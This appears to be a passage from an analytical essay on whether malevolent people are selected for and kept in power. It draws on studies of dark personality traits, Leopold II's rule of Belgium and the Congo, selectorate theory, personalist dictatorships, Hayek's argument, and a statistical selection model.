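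The first figure is hard to interpret because the survey began the day after each election. Someone who has just lost may be more willing to agree that he wants his rivals to fail. Losing could therefore have caused the difference, so it doesn't prove that voters recognize candidates' dark traits.

Other contests for power may reward different people. *What is malevolence?* cites research suggesting that narcissism is more useful in turbulent times, and that revolutionary politics selects for ambition, ruthlessness and risk tolerance. Revolutionary movements may also lack the kind of personnel department that most companies have to discipline aggressive employees, so perhaps only a more aggressive member can restrain an aggressive one.

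### Do they keep it?

There is much less research on who keeps power. The corporate study by Babiak and his colleagues offers one clue to how psychopathic managers might keep their positions. According to *What is malevolence?*, the managers with psychopathic traits were relatively poor at managing people and working in a team, and their subordinates gave them bad reviews. But they came across as good communicators and strategic thinkers, and their superiors sometimes rated them highly.

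In most companies, superiors decide who gets promoted and who gets fired. A manager who charms his superiors and mistreats his staff may therefore be quite safe, as long as the two groups rarely talk. The same manager might not last a year if his staff could vote him out, so keeping power may depend partly on who judges the manager.

However, the study assessed the managers only once, so it could not show who stayed. Their companies had also already picked them all for development. Psychopathic managers whose bosses had found them out would no longer have been there to assess.

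In the United States Senate, leaders depend more on their colleagues. In *Virtues, Vices, and Political Influence in the U.S. Senate*, ten Brinke and colleagues (2016) coded senators' nonverbal behaviour in speeches for signs of virtues, such as courage, and vices, such as psychopathy. They measured influence by how readily other senators cosponsored a senator's bills. Senators who showed signs of virtue gained influence after taking on leadership roles, while those who showed signs of psychopathy gained none or lost some. Summarising her research in an interview for *How many politicians are psychopaths?*, ten Brinke said that politicians with more psychopathic traits become less effective as they rise in the congressional hierarchy.

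A senator needs other senators' votes and will need them again next year, so a reputation for using people would plausibly reduce his influence. But a speech is a doubtful basis for judging psychopathy. A cold manner may reflect nerves or a media consultant's advice, and a skilled manipulator can probably look warm for ten minutes. Influence also differs from keeping power, because voters decide whether a senator stays, and they may re-elect someone whose colleagues avoid him.

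In the German survey, sitting members and challengers had nearly the same scores for dark traits. Members should have scored higher if dark politicians were better at keeping office. That result is weak, partly because members were less likely to answer, and perhaps those with the most to hide were the least likely of all. Maier and colleagues also cite a study of populist candidates, by Nai and Martínez i Coma (2019), in which incumbents had higher levels of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism than challengers. Both studies compare different people at a single time, so neither shows what happens to a dark politician's career.

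A better study would measure malevolent traits in a group of new office-holders in their first month, then record who was still in office ten years later and why the others had left. The reasons matter because a leader who resigns to make more money elsewhere has not lost power in the same way as one whose party threw him out.

### How large is the selection effect?

Malevolent people probably seek power more often than others. People with dark traits say they want power more than other people do, and the German candidates scored higher on these traits than the available comparison groups. The true gap between candidates and the public could be half a standard deviation or much smaller, because nobody knows how much of the measured gap comes from the milder questions.

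Malevolent traits seem to have only a small effect on who wins power. Narcissism helps a little, mainly through extraversion, and psychopathic tendencies have at most a weak positive link with becoming a leader. General disagreeableness makes no measurable difference in ordinary careers. In the German elections the effect may even have been slightly negative, with a gap of 0.13 points, or about a fifth of a standard deviation, but the timing of the survey makes this uncertain.

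It is not even clear whether dark traits help or hurt people in keeping power. They may protect a manager whose boss admires him but harm a politician whose colleagues have to work with him.

Nearly all these estimates come from democracies, mostly from workplaces and elections where competitors usually obey the rules. *What is malevolence?* warns that some environments may select for malevolence so strongly that its frequency in the general population hardly matters, and gives the leadership of North Korea as a possible example. Someone who refuses to denounce his friends might miss a promotion in a German company, but in a violent dictatorship he might be killed, which would leave only people willing to denounce their friends to compete for the top positions.

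## Does unchecked rule make dictators worse?

Researchers have to rely on history because they can't make people dictators at random, and dictators are unlikely to answer a personality questionnaire honestly. One of the most useful cases is a king who ruled two countries at the same time, one with an elected parliament and one with almost no checks on him.

### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

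Leopold II was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909. From 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, a vast area of central Africa. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, treats this as a natural experiment, because the same man with the same upbringing ruled both places at once.

In Belgium, Leopold supported reforms that were progressive for their day. Workers gained the right to strike in 1873. In 1886 he backed a large road and railway building programme to reduce unemployment, and in 1889 he backed a law banning the employment of children under twelve.

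Leopold, who never set foot in the Congo, imposed rubber quotas there and had a police force, the Force Publique, enforce them. The police earned low salaries plus commissions on what they delivered. They also earned rewards for killing rebels and used severed hands as proof, so they began mutilating people indiscriminately to raise the count. A Danish missionary who watched a soldier kill a man reported the soldier's excuse: "They kill us if we don't bring the rubber." Histories that Bueno de Mesquita cites put the number of people killed at up to ten million.

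Leopold went on supporting reforms in Belgium while his agents committed atrocities in the Congo. If owning the Congo had made him callous in general, one might expect him to have become a worse king of Belgium too. His support for reform doesn't prove that his character stayed the same, however, since the Belgian parliament would have stopped a callous king from doing much harm. Anyone who judged him only by his conduct in Belgium would have badly misjudged what he was capable of.

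### Selectorate theory

Bueno de Mesquita uses selectorate theory, which he and three colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), to explain the contrast. The theory assumes that all rulers want to stay in power and, once their position is secure, to control as much money as they can. They differ in whose support they need. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader and some chance of receiving the privileges that leaders give their supporters. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader can't do without.

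The size of the winning coalition determines how a ruler buys support. Suppose he has $100 million a year to spend. If he needs 1,000 supporters, he can offer each of them up to $100,000, which will please them far more than a new school. If he needs a million supporters, the same money comes to $100 each, and he'll probably win more support by spending it on schools and clean water, which also benefit people who don't support him.

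A ruler can keep more for himself when his supporters are easier to replace. Suppose he has $100 million and draws his 1,000 supporters from a selectorate of 10,000. A rival promises one of them $100,000 to switch sides, but once in power the rival can choose his 1,000 supporters afresh. The defector has about a one in ten chance of being chosen, so the promise is worth about $10,000 to him. The ruler can keep his supporters loyal by paying each of them slightly more than that, about $10 million in total, which leaves him nearly $90 million. If the selectorate had only 2,000 members, a defector's chance would be one in two, and the ruler would have to pay about $50 million.

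In the Congo, Leopold depended only on the armed men he paid, so the theory predicts that he would enrich them and himself and spend almost nothing on anyone else. In Belgium, he needed ministers who in turn needed voters, so it predicts that he would spend more on the public. The theory predicts this difference even if his character was the same in both places.

A ruler's character still matters under this theory. The ruler in the example can steal his $90 million or spend it on hospitals. Bueno de Mesquita thinks Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping of China were civic-minded autocrats, though he believes there are few of them. A ruler who needs a large coalition has to act as if he were civic-minded, whatever he is like. If the theory is right, a ruler's character should matter most where the fewest people can restrain him.

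Leopold's case also fits the theory less well than Bueno de Mesquita suggests. Early in the reign, only 137,000 of nearly six million Belgians could vote, and Belgium did not give all men a vote until 1893. Most of the workers and children who benefited from the earlier reforms therefore could not vote. Leopold may have feared unrest, or he may have cared about poor Belgians but not about the Congolese. Bueno de Mesquita also credits Leopold with speeding up Belgium's economic growth, but his regression implies that energy use grew about half as fast each year during the reign as in the rest of the period from 1830 to 1991.

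Racism is a rival explanation for how Leopold treated the Congolese. To test it, Bueno de Mesquita compares him with Mobutu Sese Seko, who took power in the independent Congo in 1965 and soon eliminated competitive elections. Mobutu was Congolese himself, but he also relied on a small coalition and looted the country. This is good evidence that a ruler doesn't have to be racist to plunder the Congo, but it doesn't show that racism had no effect on Leopold. By Bueno de Mesquita's own figures, Leopold was responsible for millions of deaths and Mobutu for hundreds of thousands. Something besides coalition size must explain so large a difference, and Leopold's contempt for Africans could be part of it.

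The comparison also can't rule out malevolence, since both men may have been unusually callous. Bueno de Mesquita concludes that the ruler of the Congo comes closest to the real Leopold, because Leopold inherited the Belgian constitution but was free to design the Congo's government. That is a reasonable inference about Leopold's preferences, but it is hard to reconcile with Bueno de Mesquita's claim that any unconstrained leader would have exploited the Congo in the same way. If that claim is right, Leopold's conduct there is weak evidence about him in particular.

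### How experts rate the personalities of autocrats

A more direct approach is to ask experts what autocrats are like. *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) used ratings of 157 candidates who competed in 81 elections worldwide between 2016 and 2019. More than 1,800 scholars took part, with an average of about six per candidate. They rated each trait from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high) using two statements, such as that the candidate "tends to be callous or insensitive".

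Nai and Toros then picked out 14 right-wing leaders whom political observers often describe as autocrats. The sample excludes countries without competitive elections, such as China and North Korea, so the study covers elected leaders with autocratic tendencies. Unlike Stalin, most of them faced courts, opposition parties and journalists.

| Trait | Autocrats | All other candidates | Other right-wing candidates |
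|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.15 | 2.55 |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.77 | 2.99 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.18 | 2.45 |
| Emotional stability | 1.60 | 2.26 | 2.05 |

The autocrats also scored lower on agreeableness but did not differ significantly from the others in conscientiousness or openness. Nai and Toros understate the gap in psychopathy. They report it as 0.67 of a standard deviation, using a formula that assumes two groups of equal size. The groups had 14 and 143 members, so the same test result implies a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations.

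Even a gap that large may be weak evidence about character. Experts who have never met a leader have to judge him by what he says and does in public. If he has defended torture or threatened journalists, they will call him callous, and other observers will call him an autocrat for the same reasons. Nai and Toros point out that they classified the leaders separately, without asking the experts who was an autocrat. This helps less than it seems to, because the classification and the ratings draw on the same public record.

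The ratings also look rather like overall judgments of each leader. A single dimension, with the three dark traits at one end and agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability at the other, accounts for 53% of the variation across all eight traits. Experts who dislike a leader might rate him worse on every trait, though politicians' personalities may really be that simple. The experts leaned slightly to the left on average, and comparing the autocrats only with other right-wing candidates reduces the gap in psychopathy from 0.90 to 0.50 points. In earlier work, experts and students largely agreed about selected politicians, but this could be because they had seen the same news.

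The ratings also cannot show whether power made the autocrats worse. Nai and Toros compared autocrats who had all held national power with a group that included many candidates who never had, and the study has no ratings from early in the autocrats' careers.

### Hitler, Stalin and Mao

Althaus and Baumann base their argument on the worst dictators of the twentieth century. They report that Stalin turned on old friends and comrades, gave detailed instructions for torturing people and ordered the victims' loved ones to watch. Mao enjoyed watching torture, according to a biography they cite. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and had their deaths filmed. His minister Albert Speer said that Hitler "loved the film". All three dictators also spent enormous resources on cults of personality, which Althaus and Baumann take as a sign of extreme narcissism.

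Cruelty with no practical use is the best evidence of sadism, better than the fact that millions died. A frightened ruler has a reason to execute people who plotted against him, but watching a film of the executions again and again does nothing for his safety. Such evidence is also the easiest kind to invent or embellish. Speer, for example, had good reason after the war to present himself as a bystander to Hitler's crimes. Public cruelty is harder to interpret because it frightens other opponents, and in a movement that expects its leaders to be merciless, an ordinary person may order torture to prove that he belongs.

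Althaus and Baumann accept that hindsight affects even honest witnesses. Looking at what people thought of the dictators at the time reduces this problem, and many were favourably impressed. Chamberlain trusted Hitler for too long. Truman thought Stalin would stand by his agreements, and Churchill said he did not think he was wrong to trust Stalin. Althaus and Baumann conclude that people are bad at detecting malevolence, though they note that allies may have praised Stalin for political reasons. In the forum version of their essay, they add that many people did suspect the dictators, but that accusing them was dangerous and easy to dismiss as slander.

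These mistaken judgements make it difficult to establish what the dictators were like before they had power, though they don't show that the dictators were normal. A man can't order torture until people obey him, so most of the vivid evidence of their cruelty dates from after they had power over others. That evidence is equally consistent with cruel men rising to the top and with decades of being obeyed making them cruel.

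The choice of cases makes this harder still. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of all dictators have strong dark traits, and that these traits make no difference to how many people a dictator kills. There would still be about a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) that all three of the deadliest dictators had dark traits. To show that the traits matter, researchers would have to compare dictators who have them with dictators who don't. Althaus and Baumann also name Mussolini, Ceaușescu and Duvalier as malevolent, but none of them killed as many people as the other three did, so dark traits alone are not enough for killing on that scale.

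The best comparison in their essay is between Stalin and two of his successors. Khrushchev and Gorbachev shared most of Stalin's ideology and led the same party but caused far less harm, which is hard to explain by ideology alone. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of character either, because Stalin's colleagues had learned what an unchecked leader could do to them. They removed Khrushchev in 1964, whereas nobody had managed to remove Stalin. Khrushchev may have caused less harm because he was kinder or because he needed the support of more people.

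#### Fanaticism and incompetence

A sincere fanatic can kill huge numbers of people because he believes the future of his nation or class depends on it. Althaus and Baumann accept that extremist ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger impact on history than leaders' personalities. But they argue that people with dark traits are more likely to adopt such ideologies, and that leaders can make them more harmful, as Stalin and Mao did with communism. The studies they cite link dark traits with extremism, but mostly among ordinary people whose extremism was measured by surveys.

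Fanaticism and malevolence may also overlap. The definition of D includes beliefs that justify harming others, and a fanatical ideology provides such beliefs. Someone who joins a movement because he believes in it may also enjoy being allowed to hurt people. To separate conviction from malevolence, one would have to look at what a ruler does when cruelty doesn't serve the cause. A fanatic who cares about his goal should want to know that a policy is failing, while a man who mostly wants power or revenge may continue it anyway.

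Incompetence explains some disasters better than others. The Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to transform Chinese farming and industry within a few years, ended in a famine that killed millions. Bueno de Mesquita thinks Mao wanted to improve the lot of the poor but had ruinous ideas about how to do it. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin cite the same episode, along with Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union, and argue that such decisions typically involve a miscalculation by the leader and institutions that give better-informed subordinates no chance to stop it.

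In their model, repression and bad decisions also reinforce each other. This could happen because a ruler who has jailed many people has more to fear from losing power, so he prefers loyal officials to competent ones. These officials tell him what he wants to hear, his policies fail, and he needs more repression to stay in power. In time he may look much like a leader with hubris syndrome.

But incompetence explains the start of a famine better than its continuation. Once a ruler learns that people are starving, he can change course, and one who cares about them has a strong reason to do so. If he carries on, he may not believe the reports, he may think the cause is worth the deaths, or he may not care. Nobody can tell from the death toll which of these applied to Mao.

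The Holocaust is different, because the killing was the purpose of the policy. Whatever Hitler was like in private, he plainly wanted Jews dead. The dispute is about whether his hatred came from a broader malevolent disposition or from an ideology that could have produced the same hatred in a man with an otherwise ordinary personality.

### When one man takes over a dictatorship

Some dictators share power with a party or a group of officers, while others gain personal control over policy and appointments. If unchecked power leads to more harm, dictatorships should become more brutal as one person takes over. *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, 2020) measures personal control by degree, instead of classing each dictatorship as personalist or not, and concludes that greater personal control leads to more repression and less respect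 for human rights.

Measuring a dictator's power by degrees matters because it can change during his rule. He may start as the first among several generals and spend ten years removing the others. A researcher can then check whether repression rises after he gains power, rather than comparing countries such as North Korea and Vietnam, which may differ in other ways.

It is hard to establish whether dictators concentrate power before they become more repressive. A dictator often takes personal control by arresting the people who could have stopped him, so some of the repression is how he concentrates power, not a result of it. A failed coup could also cause both the repression and the concentration of power, by frightening the dictator and giving him an excuse to remove his rivals.

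Even if personalisation comes first, the dictator might have become crueller, or he might have been cruel all along and now have nobody to restrain him. Selectorate theory predicts the same sequence without assuming that he is cruel. According to Bueno de Mesquita, autocrats are in more danger than democratic leaders during their first year or two, so they have reason to behave like democrats until they consolidate power. Those who survive that period are much safer and can show their "true colors". To the people he rules, such a dictator will seem to have been corrupted by power, as a Brazilian mayor might when he starts to steal in his last term.

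Much of a dictator's violence seems to depend on who threatens him. *A Dictator's Toolkit* (Frantz and Kendall-Taylor, 2014) studied what happens when dictators give potential rivals a place in the system. The dictator then has less need for broad restrictions on the whole population, which breed discontent. But the rivals may use their new positions to build support against him, which gives him a reason to use more violence against them as individuals. A ruler who simply liked cruelty would have no obvious reason to follow this pattern.

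One-man rule is also associated with economic harm. In *The Personalist Penalty*, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) compared economic growth under different kinds of government, using eight sets of GDP figures and six measures of personalism. Whenever autocracies grew more slowly than democracies, the difference was concentrated in personalist regimes. Dictatorships with stronger institutions grew about as fast as democracies. Low private investment, poor public services and conflict seem to explain the gap. A dictator can cause all three by protecting his own position, without wanting anyone to suffer.

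### Kings who inherited power

Nearly all dictators had to fight for power, whereas a king's eldest son inherited it whether he was gentle or cruel.

In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025) studied whether the ability of European monarchs affected how well their states did between the tenth and eighteenth centuries. An early version covered 331 monarchs in 13 states. Using historical records, they rated 124 as clearly incapable, 120 as clearly capable and 87 as neither, according to the UCLA Anderson Review.

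Hindsight could have distorted these ratings too, so Ottinger and Voigtländer looked at how closely related each monarch's parents were. European dynasties intermarried for centuries, and the children of closely related parents tended to be less able. A king's reign could not have affected how closely his parents were related. If states did worse under the more inbred kings, that is evidence that ability mattered, not just that historians overrate successful rulers.

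The early version of the study, NBER's *Do Leaders Matter?* (2021), found a large effect. When a monarch's ability was one standard deviation higher, the state performed 0.7 standard deviations better. The method assumes that inbreeding affected states only through the ruler's ability. That is debatable, since marriages between cousins may also have come with particular alliances or succession disputes.

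Ottinger and Voigtländer found that a monarch's ability affected how the state fared only where the monarch was largely unconstrained. Where a parliament checked the monarch, an incapable king did his state no measurable harm. This fits selectorate theory's prediction that a ruler's personal qualities matter most when few people can restrain the ruler.

The study measured monarchs' ability, not their malevolence, so it doesn't show whether cruelty works in the same way. A clever and merciless king might manage the state's finances very well. More capable monarchs also tended to expand their territory, which counts as success for the state but could be a disaster for the people they conquered. Nobody seems to have used a similar method to find out whether cruel monarchs killed more people than kind ones, or whether absolute monarchs became crueller the longer they reigned.

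Leopold inherited his throne, so he didn't have to win it in a ruthless contest. But he did seek out the Congo, after several failed attempts to acquire colonies elsewhere. Many kings of his time might have behaved just as badly with a private colony, but he was the one who wanted one enough to keep trying.

### How much of the harm requires a malevolent ruler?

If someone of ordinary character replaced a dictator, faced the same rivals, got the same reports and wanted to survive, he would probably still buy the army's loyalty with public money and arrest some of the people plotting against him. He might also start a disastrous economic policy if he believed in it. These acts make up much of what ordinary dictatorships do to people, and none of them requires malevolent traits.

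The replacement would be more likely to make a difference later. A man who cares about other people has a reason to stop a famine, to release prisoners who are no longer a threat and to spend some of his spare money on hospitals. Malevolence may therefore cause most of its harm by removing the reasons to stop, which would make it an important cause of deaths even in disasters that began as honest mistakes.

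How much harm requires malevolence also depends on whether indifference counts as malevolence. Althaus and Baumann wrote in 2020 that many of the world's biggest problems come from incompetence, irrationality and indifference, and not primarily from malevolent intent. *What is malevolence?* uses a broader definition, under which failing to value other people's well-being is itself malevolent. Indifference is involved in much of what dictators do. A wish to see people suffer is necessary for only a small part of it, such as torture for its own sake or the extermination of a hated group, though such exterminations can kill millions.

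Indifference of that kind may not require an unusual personality. Leopold supported limits on child labour in Belgium while his police were cutting off children's hands in the Congo, which he owned but never visited. Many people who are kind to those around them care very little about strangers far away, but most of them never have that kind of power over those strangers.

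## Why might greater concentration of power bring worse people to the top?

When one person takes over powers that twenty ministers used to share, the remaining job is worth far more than any of the old ones. Different people may want it, and they will probably fight harder to get it. Fewer colleagues are left who could refuse it to someone they distrust. These changes could make the eventual winner worse than the people he replaced, though a more valuable job can also attract better candidates.

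### A bigger prize

*Bad politicians* (Caselli and Morelli, 2004) presents a model in which a more valuable office attracts better people, even though it seems natural to expect greedier ones. "Better" here means more competent, or able to provide the same public services for less tax.

In their model, able people earn more than others in private life, but public office is worth the same to everyone who holds it, counting salary, status and what a politician can earn afterwards. Candidates who lose don't get back what they put into running. Voters all prefer able candidates but have to judge by appearances, which are right more often than not but let some less able people pass as able.

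An able person who makes a good impression runs for office if

*P*(π − λ) ≥ φ

where *P* is the chance of winning, π is the value of office, λ is the income an able person earns in private life, and φ is the cost of running. This is Black's formula for deciding whether to run, with the benefit of office measured against the career that the candidate gives up. A less able person who makes an equally good impression has the same chance of winning but gives up a smaller income. He therefore runs whenever able people find it worthwhile, and sometimes when they don't.

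Suppose an able person earns $100,000, office is worth $140,000 and a campaign costs $20,000. Winning gains her $40,000 before campaign costs, so she runs only if her chance of winning is at least one in two. There are 50 offices, and 20 less able people can pass as able. All 20 run. Able people join them until there are 100 candidates, when the chance of winning has fallen to one in two. Voters can't tell the 100 apart, so on average 80% of the winners are able.

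If the number of offices falls to 25 and nothing else changes, able people stop entering once there are 50 candidates, because the chance of winning is already one in two. The 20 less able people still run, so only 60% of the winners are able. Caselli and Morelli prove more generally that having fewer offices never improves the quality of the people elected and can reduce it.

The earlier working paper, *Bad Politicians* (Caselli and Morelli, 2001), has the same result for honesty. There, everyone has the same private income, but dishonest people gain more from office because they collect bribes on top of its legitimate rewards. Each dishonest official also collects more in bribes when there are fewer offices, because each official deals with more citizens.

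But concentrating power usually makes the remaining offices more valuable. If office is now worth $180,000, an able person gains $80,000 by winning and will run even with only a one in four chance. The field grows back to 100 candidates, and 80% of the winners are able again. In this example, halving the number of offices doesn't lower the share of able winners if it also doubles what an able person gains from winning.

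This is reassuring only if the extra value is legitimate. Caselli and Morelli mean rewards such as a salary, public respect and satisfaction in doing the job well, which appeal to honest people as much as to dishonest ones. A reformer might also want an office more if it lets her change more. We can infer much less from the model about an office whose main attraction is the chance to steal from the treasury.

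*The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2012) studies what happens when politicians have more public money to steal. In its model, a mayor divides a budget between public services and himself. Voters don't see the theft, and judge the mayor's competence by the services they get. Stealing $100,000 shrinks services by a tenth if the budget is $1 million, but by only a hundredth if it is $10 million. Voters barely notice the smaller cut, so a larger budget makes theft safer.

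Brollo and her colleagues also assume that educated people lose more if they are caught, because they have better careers. Stealing is therefore worth more to less educated people, and a larger budget draws more of them into politics. Voters are then less inclined to replace a corrupt mayor, because the alternatives look weak.

The researchers tested the model in Brazil, where the federal money that a town receives jumps when its population crosses certain thresholds. Towns just above or just below a threshold should otherwise be much alike, just as candidates who narrowly win elections should be much like those who narrowly lose. Some towns received the wrong amount for their population, so they used the thresholds to isolate the differences in funding that the rules had caused.

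A 10% increase in federal transfers raised the share of towns with corruption, broadly defined, by 4.7 percentage points, and the share with severe corruption by 7.3 points. The share of the mayor's challengers with a college degree fell by 2.7 points. Mayors who received more money were also 4 points more likely to win re-election. Voters seemed to punish corruption less in towns just above the thresholds, and extra money increased corruption more where the challengers were less educated. Both patterns fit the model.

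This is good evidence that a bigger prize can change who competes for it, but the change was small and concerned education, not malevolence, and educated people can be callous too. Even in the model, less educated politicians steal more because they have less to lose, not because they care less about other people. Part of the rise in corruption also came from a change in how sitting mayors behaved once they had more money that voters couldn't keep track of.

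The two models are compatible because they consider different rewards of office. Doubling a mayor's salary should attract people with good careers elsewhere, while doubling the money he can divert should attract people who would divert it. Concentrating power probably has some of both effects. A president who takes control of the courts and the central bank can achieve more, but he can also steal more with less fear of prosecution.

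### A harsher contest

In "Why the Worst Get on Top", a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), the economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument that absolute power goes to bad people. He was answering people who thought the cruelty of Nazi Germany was an accident of who had founded the regime, and that decent people could run the same kind of system for everyone's benefit. Hayek replied that a dictator who tries to direct a whole society soon has to choose between ignoring ordinary morals and failing, so unscrupulous people will do better than others in such a system, whoever sets it up.

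Part of his argument is about how a movement becomes large enough to impose its will. It needs many people who agree on what they want, and Hayek gives three reasons why these are unlikely to be a society's best people:

- Educated and intelligent people tend to differ in their views and tastes, so the largest group that agrees will have lower moral and intellectual standards.
- A would-be dictator can enlarge this group with gullible people who have no firm convictions and will accept any creed they hear loudly and often enough.
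- People agree more easily on hating an enemy than on a positive plan, so a leader who wants total loyalty will give them somebody to hate.

Hayek's claim about educated people is the weakest. He offers no evidence for it, and the values people share need not be bad. The first two reasons are also about followers, who may be gullible without being cruel. Hayek thinks most supporters of such regimes act out of unselfish devotion to an ideal. The point about hatred is more relevant to the character of leaders, because if stirring up hatred wins support, a politician who is willing to do it has an advantage.

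The other part of the argument, about how people rise within a dictatorship, is more convincing. A totalitarian state has many jobs that involve cruelty, deception or spying, and Hayek thinks these jobs lead to the highest positions, so that "the readiness to do bad things becomes a path to promotion and power". People with ordinary morals will avoid running a concentration camp, for example, while those who don't mind will get ahead.

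These jobs also offer a decent person very little. The leader alone decides what the state is for, so an official can't use his position to pursue his own ideals. According to Hayek, the only rewards left are the pleasures of having power and being obeyed. He quotes the economist Frank Knight, who thought the people in charge of such a state were about as likely to dislike power as a tender-hearted person was to become the whipping-master on a slave plantation.

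Hayek gives examples but no data on the character of officials, so his argument is a hypothesis about selection. It also depends on how a leader reaches power. A king's heir, or a prime minister who takes emergency powers after an ordinary election, may never have had to run a secret police force. Hayek was writing about states that try to plan everything, but a small group could hold a great deal of power without attempting that. His argument also explains the character of a dictator's lieutenants, and of any successor from among them, better than that of the regime's founder.

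People can be ready to do bad things without being malevolent. A fanatic who hates shooting hostages but considers it his duty would be as ready to do it as a man who feels nothing. Hayek expects the dictator to prefer the man who feels nothing, because helpers with moral convictions of their own might one day disobey.

The model in *Bad politicians* also suggests that a harsher contest brings worse people to office, because it raises the cost of running. Suppose that in the original example, with 50 offices worth $140,000 each, the cost of a campaign rises from $20,000 to $30,000. An able person then needs at least a three in four chance of winning to run, the field shrinks to about 67 candidates, and the share of able winners falls from 80% to 70%. Caselli and Morelli also mention work by Dal Bó and others on groups that threaten politicians with violence, and point out that no salary will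 be high enough to attract good people if entering politics is likely to get them killed.

But the people most willing to risk serious harm may sometimes be the most principled. Some dissidents challenge dictators knowing that they will probably go to prison. A dangerous contest deters decent but cautious people, and those who remain are brave idealists, reckless people and people who expect to do the threatening themselves. Which of them wins depends on the qualities the contest rewards.

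*What is malevolence?* cites research that gives one reason to think greater concentration of power might reward malevolence. People high in D are more likely to see life as a ruthless and amoral struggle for resources and power, and so may consider tactics that others would rule out. In a contest whose rules are enforced, such as an election with independent courts, many of those tactics will get a candidate disqualified or jailed. Without enforcement they are additional ways to win, so the same person could be at a disadvantage in the first kind of contest and have an advantage in the second.

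### Fewer people who can say no

Candidates for powerful jobs usually need approval from several people or groups. A prospective minister may have to satisfy a party, a prime minister, a parliament and the press. As power becomes concentrated, some of these lose their influence over who is chosen.

Suppose that 3% of the candidates for a job are dangerous, and that a committee rejects 40% of the dangerous candidates and, by mistake, 10% of the others. If candidates need only this committee's approval, about 2% of those who get through are dangerous. If they need approval from five such committees that judge them independently, about 0.4% are. But the five committees together also reject 41% of the harmless candidates.

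Real committees rarely judge independently of each other. A candidate charming enough to fool one committee will probably fool the next, especially if its members have heard that he impressed the others. If all five always made the same mistakes, four of them would be useless. People with a veto may also use it to keep out an honest candidate who threatens their interests.

A small group that has worked with a candidate for years can judge him better than a large group can, but concentrated power tends to leave the decision to people who depend on him. A general who expects to lose his post or his life if he backs the losing side has little reason to report what he knows about the candidate.

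Vetoes also do little when nobody better is available. Caselli and Morelli show that even voters who can see exactly how able each candidate is will end up with bad politicians if good people don't run. They suggest this problem can persist because bad politicians reduce the rewards of office for good ones. An honest minister gets less respect and achieves less when her colleagues are crooks. Whether good people enter politics could therefore differ between two otherwise identical countries, depending on whether good people are already there.

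Politicians can also influence who will want to succeed them, because they set their successors' salaries and appoint the civil servants the next government will rely on. In the model, less able politicians may deliberately keep office unattractive to discourage able people from running against them. In a country with many centres of power, a rival party or a regional government might still attract good people and reverse the damage, but a ruler who makes all the appointments himself can do the same harm throughout the government.

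### Does the number of winners matter, or what the contest rewards?

A simple calculation shows how much each of these changes could matter. Suppose a million people compete for power. Each has a success score that combines everything that helps a person win, including talent, connections, ruthlessness and luck, and the people with the highest scores win. Assume that success scores and D each follow a bell curve and are measured in standard deviations from the average.

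Let *r* be the correlation between D and success. If *r* is zero, the contest takes no notice of D. If it is positive, people higher in D tend to do better, and if it is negative they tend to do worse. On average, a person's D is *r* times his success score, so for a single winner among *N* competitors

expected D of the winner = *r* × expected highest of *N* success scores

The highest of a million scores is about 4.86 standard deviations above the average. With *r* = 0.1, the winner's expected D is therefore 0.1 × 4.86 = 0.49, which is higher than the D of about 69% of people. With *r* = 0.3, it is 1.46, which is higher than the D of about 93%. If several people win, the calculation uses their average success score, which is about 3.96 for the top 100.

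| Number of winners out of a million | Average D if *r* = −0.1 | Average D if *r* = 0.1 | Average D if *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −0.27 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | −0.34 | 0.34 | 1.01 |
| 100 | −0.40 | 0.40 | 1.19 |
| 1 | −0.49 | 0.49 | 1.46 |

Going from 100 winners to one raises the average D among winners by only 0.09 if *r* is 0.1, and by 0.27 if *r* is 0.3. The effect is small because the top 100 of a million competitors already have extreme success scores, so the top scorer isn't far ahead of the rest. The number of competitors also matters little, since going from a million to a hundred million would raise the highest success score only from 4.86 to about 5.7. Raising *r* from 0.1 to 0.3 has a larger effect, increasing a sole winner's expected D by 0.97.

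Contests with fewer winners select more strongly for whatever traits they reward, so concentrating power makes the winner more malevolent if *r* is positive and less malevolent if *r* is negative. Concentration is therefore most worrying if it also changes which traits the contest rewards, for example by replacing elections with purges.

Sole winners would also vary widely around the average. Suppose the 3% of people with the highest D are dangerous. The probability that a sole winner is one of them would be about 1% if *r* is −0.1, 3% if *r* is zero, 8% if *r* is 0.1 and 33% if *r* is 0.3. Even a fairly weak correlation can therefore greatly change the chance of a dangerous winner. But even if *r* is 0.3, most sole winners would not be dangerous, because success would still depend mostly on other things.

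In ordinary workplaces and elections, the correlation between dark traits and success seems to be close to zero. Hayek's argument implies that it is much higher in a totalitarian state, but nobody has measured it there. The calculation also assumes that the relationship is linear even at the extremes. If some ruthlessness helps but a lot frightens away allies, the most successful people could be moderately malevolent rather than extremely so. And a million people never compete on equal terms, since a dictator's son, for example, starts far ahead.

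### Does the society produce more malevolent people?

The calculation treats the population's level of D as fixed, but that level may depend on how a country is governed. In *Aversive societal conditions explain differences in dark personality across countries*, Zettler, Lilleholt and colleagues (2025) looked at whether people had higher D in places with a history of corruption, inequality, poverty and violence. According to *Dark personality traits flourish in these specific environments huge new study reveals* (Dolan, 2025), the researchers used data from more than 1.7 million people in 183 countries and over 140,000 people in the United States, and found a consistent but modest association.

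Indonesia and Mexico had higher levels of D than Denmark and New Zealand, and Louisiana and Nevada had higher levels than Utah and Vermont, according to the University of Copenhagen's article *“Dark” personality thrives in societies with corruption and inequality* (2025). In the article, Zettler suggests that people learn to put themselves first where others break rules without consequences.

If he is right, a corrupt autocracy could gradually produce more people who resemble its rulers. Even a small rise in average D would matter at the extremes. A rise of a fifth of a standard deviation, for instance, would increase the share of people above the old 3% cut-off to about 4.6%.

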